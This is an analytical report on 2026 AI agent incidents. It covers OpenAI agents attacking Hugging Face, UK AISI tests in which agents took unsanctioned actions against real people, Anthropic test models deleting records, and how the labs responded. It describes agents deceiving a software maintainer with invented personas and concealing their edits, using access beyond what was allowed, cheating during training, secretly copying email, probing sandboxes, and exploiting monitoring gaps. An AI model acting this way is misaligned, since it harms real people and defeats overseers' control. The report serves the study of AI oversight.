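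By the time OpenAI intervened, the attack had been over for a week. The agents exchanged well over 500 messages and files an hour on average, so even a quick human response would have come after many more exchanges. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish in another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. In June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The new rule is better because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

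### Unsanctioned actions in British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

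| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5's rate of 9 in 43, about 21 per cent, shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the model, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and materials that an earlier one had left for them. The other five models' 44 clean runs aren't strong evidence either. Even if those runs were independent and all five models had the same failure rate, the results would be compatible with a rate of up to about 7 per cent.

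In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm but says that in several cases human vigilance only narrowly prevented it.

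AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. The agents didn't break out of anything. Some had faulty instructions that made the challenge look impossible to solve legitimately, but others had everything they needed to solve it properly and behaved the same way. Nobody had told them not to deceive people, because AISI hadn't thought this necessary for models trained to behave well.

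AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that the people were real. An agent may have behaved worse because it mistook the real world for part of a test. If so, its behaviour depended on a belief that the overseers couldn't observe.

The two incidents differ in which conditions of control failed:

| Condition | Hugging Face breach | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Staff had seen similar behaviour for two months | Known mainly in theory |
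| Limits on access | The agents got past them | Evaluators left them loose on purpose |
| Observation | Staff had signs but didn't connect them | General security monitoring, not designed for the test |
| Time to intervene | None, since the attack had already ended | Up to three days passed before the alert, and one hour after it |

AISI's response is the better example of control by feedback. Its staff hadn't foreseen what the agents would do and needed time to understand it, but they stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. By then, the agents had been acting on the live internet since 25 July. The institute is now adding monitoring that can block an action while a test is running.

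### What people had foreseen

People had long predicted that an agent with a goal and an imperfect scorer would look for a shortcut, though nobody predicted that 700 agents would attack Hugging Face. OpenAI calls this a long-standing problem and cites its own work on it from a decade ago. In December 2025, researchers working with an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba reported that the agent had tried to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

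The severity still came as a surprise. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the breach "an absolutely wild incident". AISI says it did not anticipate how extensive and severe its agents' actions would be. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

A general forecast would have been enough to justify tighter limits and closer monitoring. OpenAI could even have measured the tendency as it grew. When it later reviewed its training records, it found that cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the incident. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original, and the training process rewarded it for doing so.

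But it's hard to forecast how often a model will misbehave in a new setting from how it behaved in an old one. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise systems that were off limits. With the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of the rate in the research setting. This is reassuring for customers, but it also means a rate measured in one setting can be wrong by a factor of 100 in another.

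A model's size doesn't reliably predict how it will behave either. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the research model that drove most of the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part.

Some incidents are harder to explain even afterwards. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI isn't sure why, but suspects the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. If so, training meant to make the model safer led to behaviour its developers hadn't foreseen.

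Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, which reports this disclosure, also describes four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September. In all four, people had mistakenly connected models to the internet during tests. One model attacked a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's and deleted records. Another read a user's personal information after trying and failing to abort. These incidents did not require great intelligence, because human error had already removed the limit that mattered, the models' isolation from the internet.

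The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, according to the same article, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. The count covers reported incidents, so it also rises when more people use agents or pay attention to their failures. Stuart Russell told a conference held by the newspaper that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, and asked how people could keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves. The incidents so far are weak evidence on that question, because they involved systems that could beat their overseers at some kinds of hacking but that people could still shut down once they noticed the problem.

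### Who wrote the accounts

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the organisations responsible for them. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved, so the evidence that the attack happened doesn't depend on OpenAI.

METR's investigation, the main outside check on OpenAI's account, was brief. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI had the right to remove confidential information, although METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

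OpenAI also decided which dates the investigators would cover. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says they were 7 to 13 July. METR says the period began on 26 June, but that virtually all the transcripts it read came from 7 July or later. Either way, the warning signs in May and OpenAI's own response were outside METR's remit. METR didn't take payment, but it acknowledges that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders in influenced some of its judgement calls while drafting.

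The reported incidents are also a selective sample, because people can report only what they notice. AISI noticed its own because an agent's use of an anonymity network set off an alarm, which a more careful agent might have avoided. OpenAI has since reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

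### Pauses and a shelved release

Besides containing the agents, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack, and of the models derived from it, in July. It also paused the use of its most advanced models in research wherever they could run code. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards has brought great cost and delay.

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model learns to repeat whatever earns it a reward. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports. That run began on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

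The new defences soon failed. On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links this pause to agents that had examined government websites in unexpected ways, but OpenAI's later statement mentions only the 20 September incident.

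OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company tested its defences during the pause by having teams of agents, run on its own models, look for ways out of the research systems. By then the company had removed most connections to the internet but kept a few for tasks such as logging and identity checks. The agents found flaws in almost all the remaining services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They found no route to the internet that was both easy to use and hidden from OpenAI's monitors.

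This is a practical way to deal with an agent whose methods people can't predict, because overseers can have a similar agent look for those methods first, under supervision. But it reveals only what the searching agents find and report. A more capable model might find more, and a model with the goal of escaping later might not report everything it finds.

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and gives them a saved copy of part of the web to practise on, as ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports. This is much closer to restricting what a model can do than to monitoring what it does. It makes training somewhat less realistic, but OpenAI says most of its work doesn't need the live internet.

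Reuters reported in September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI needed only an estimate of the model's general tendency to exceed those limits to make this decision.

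OpenAI itself made all of these decisions, as well as the decision to restart. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported on a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.
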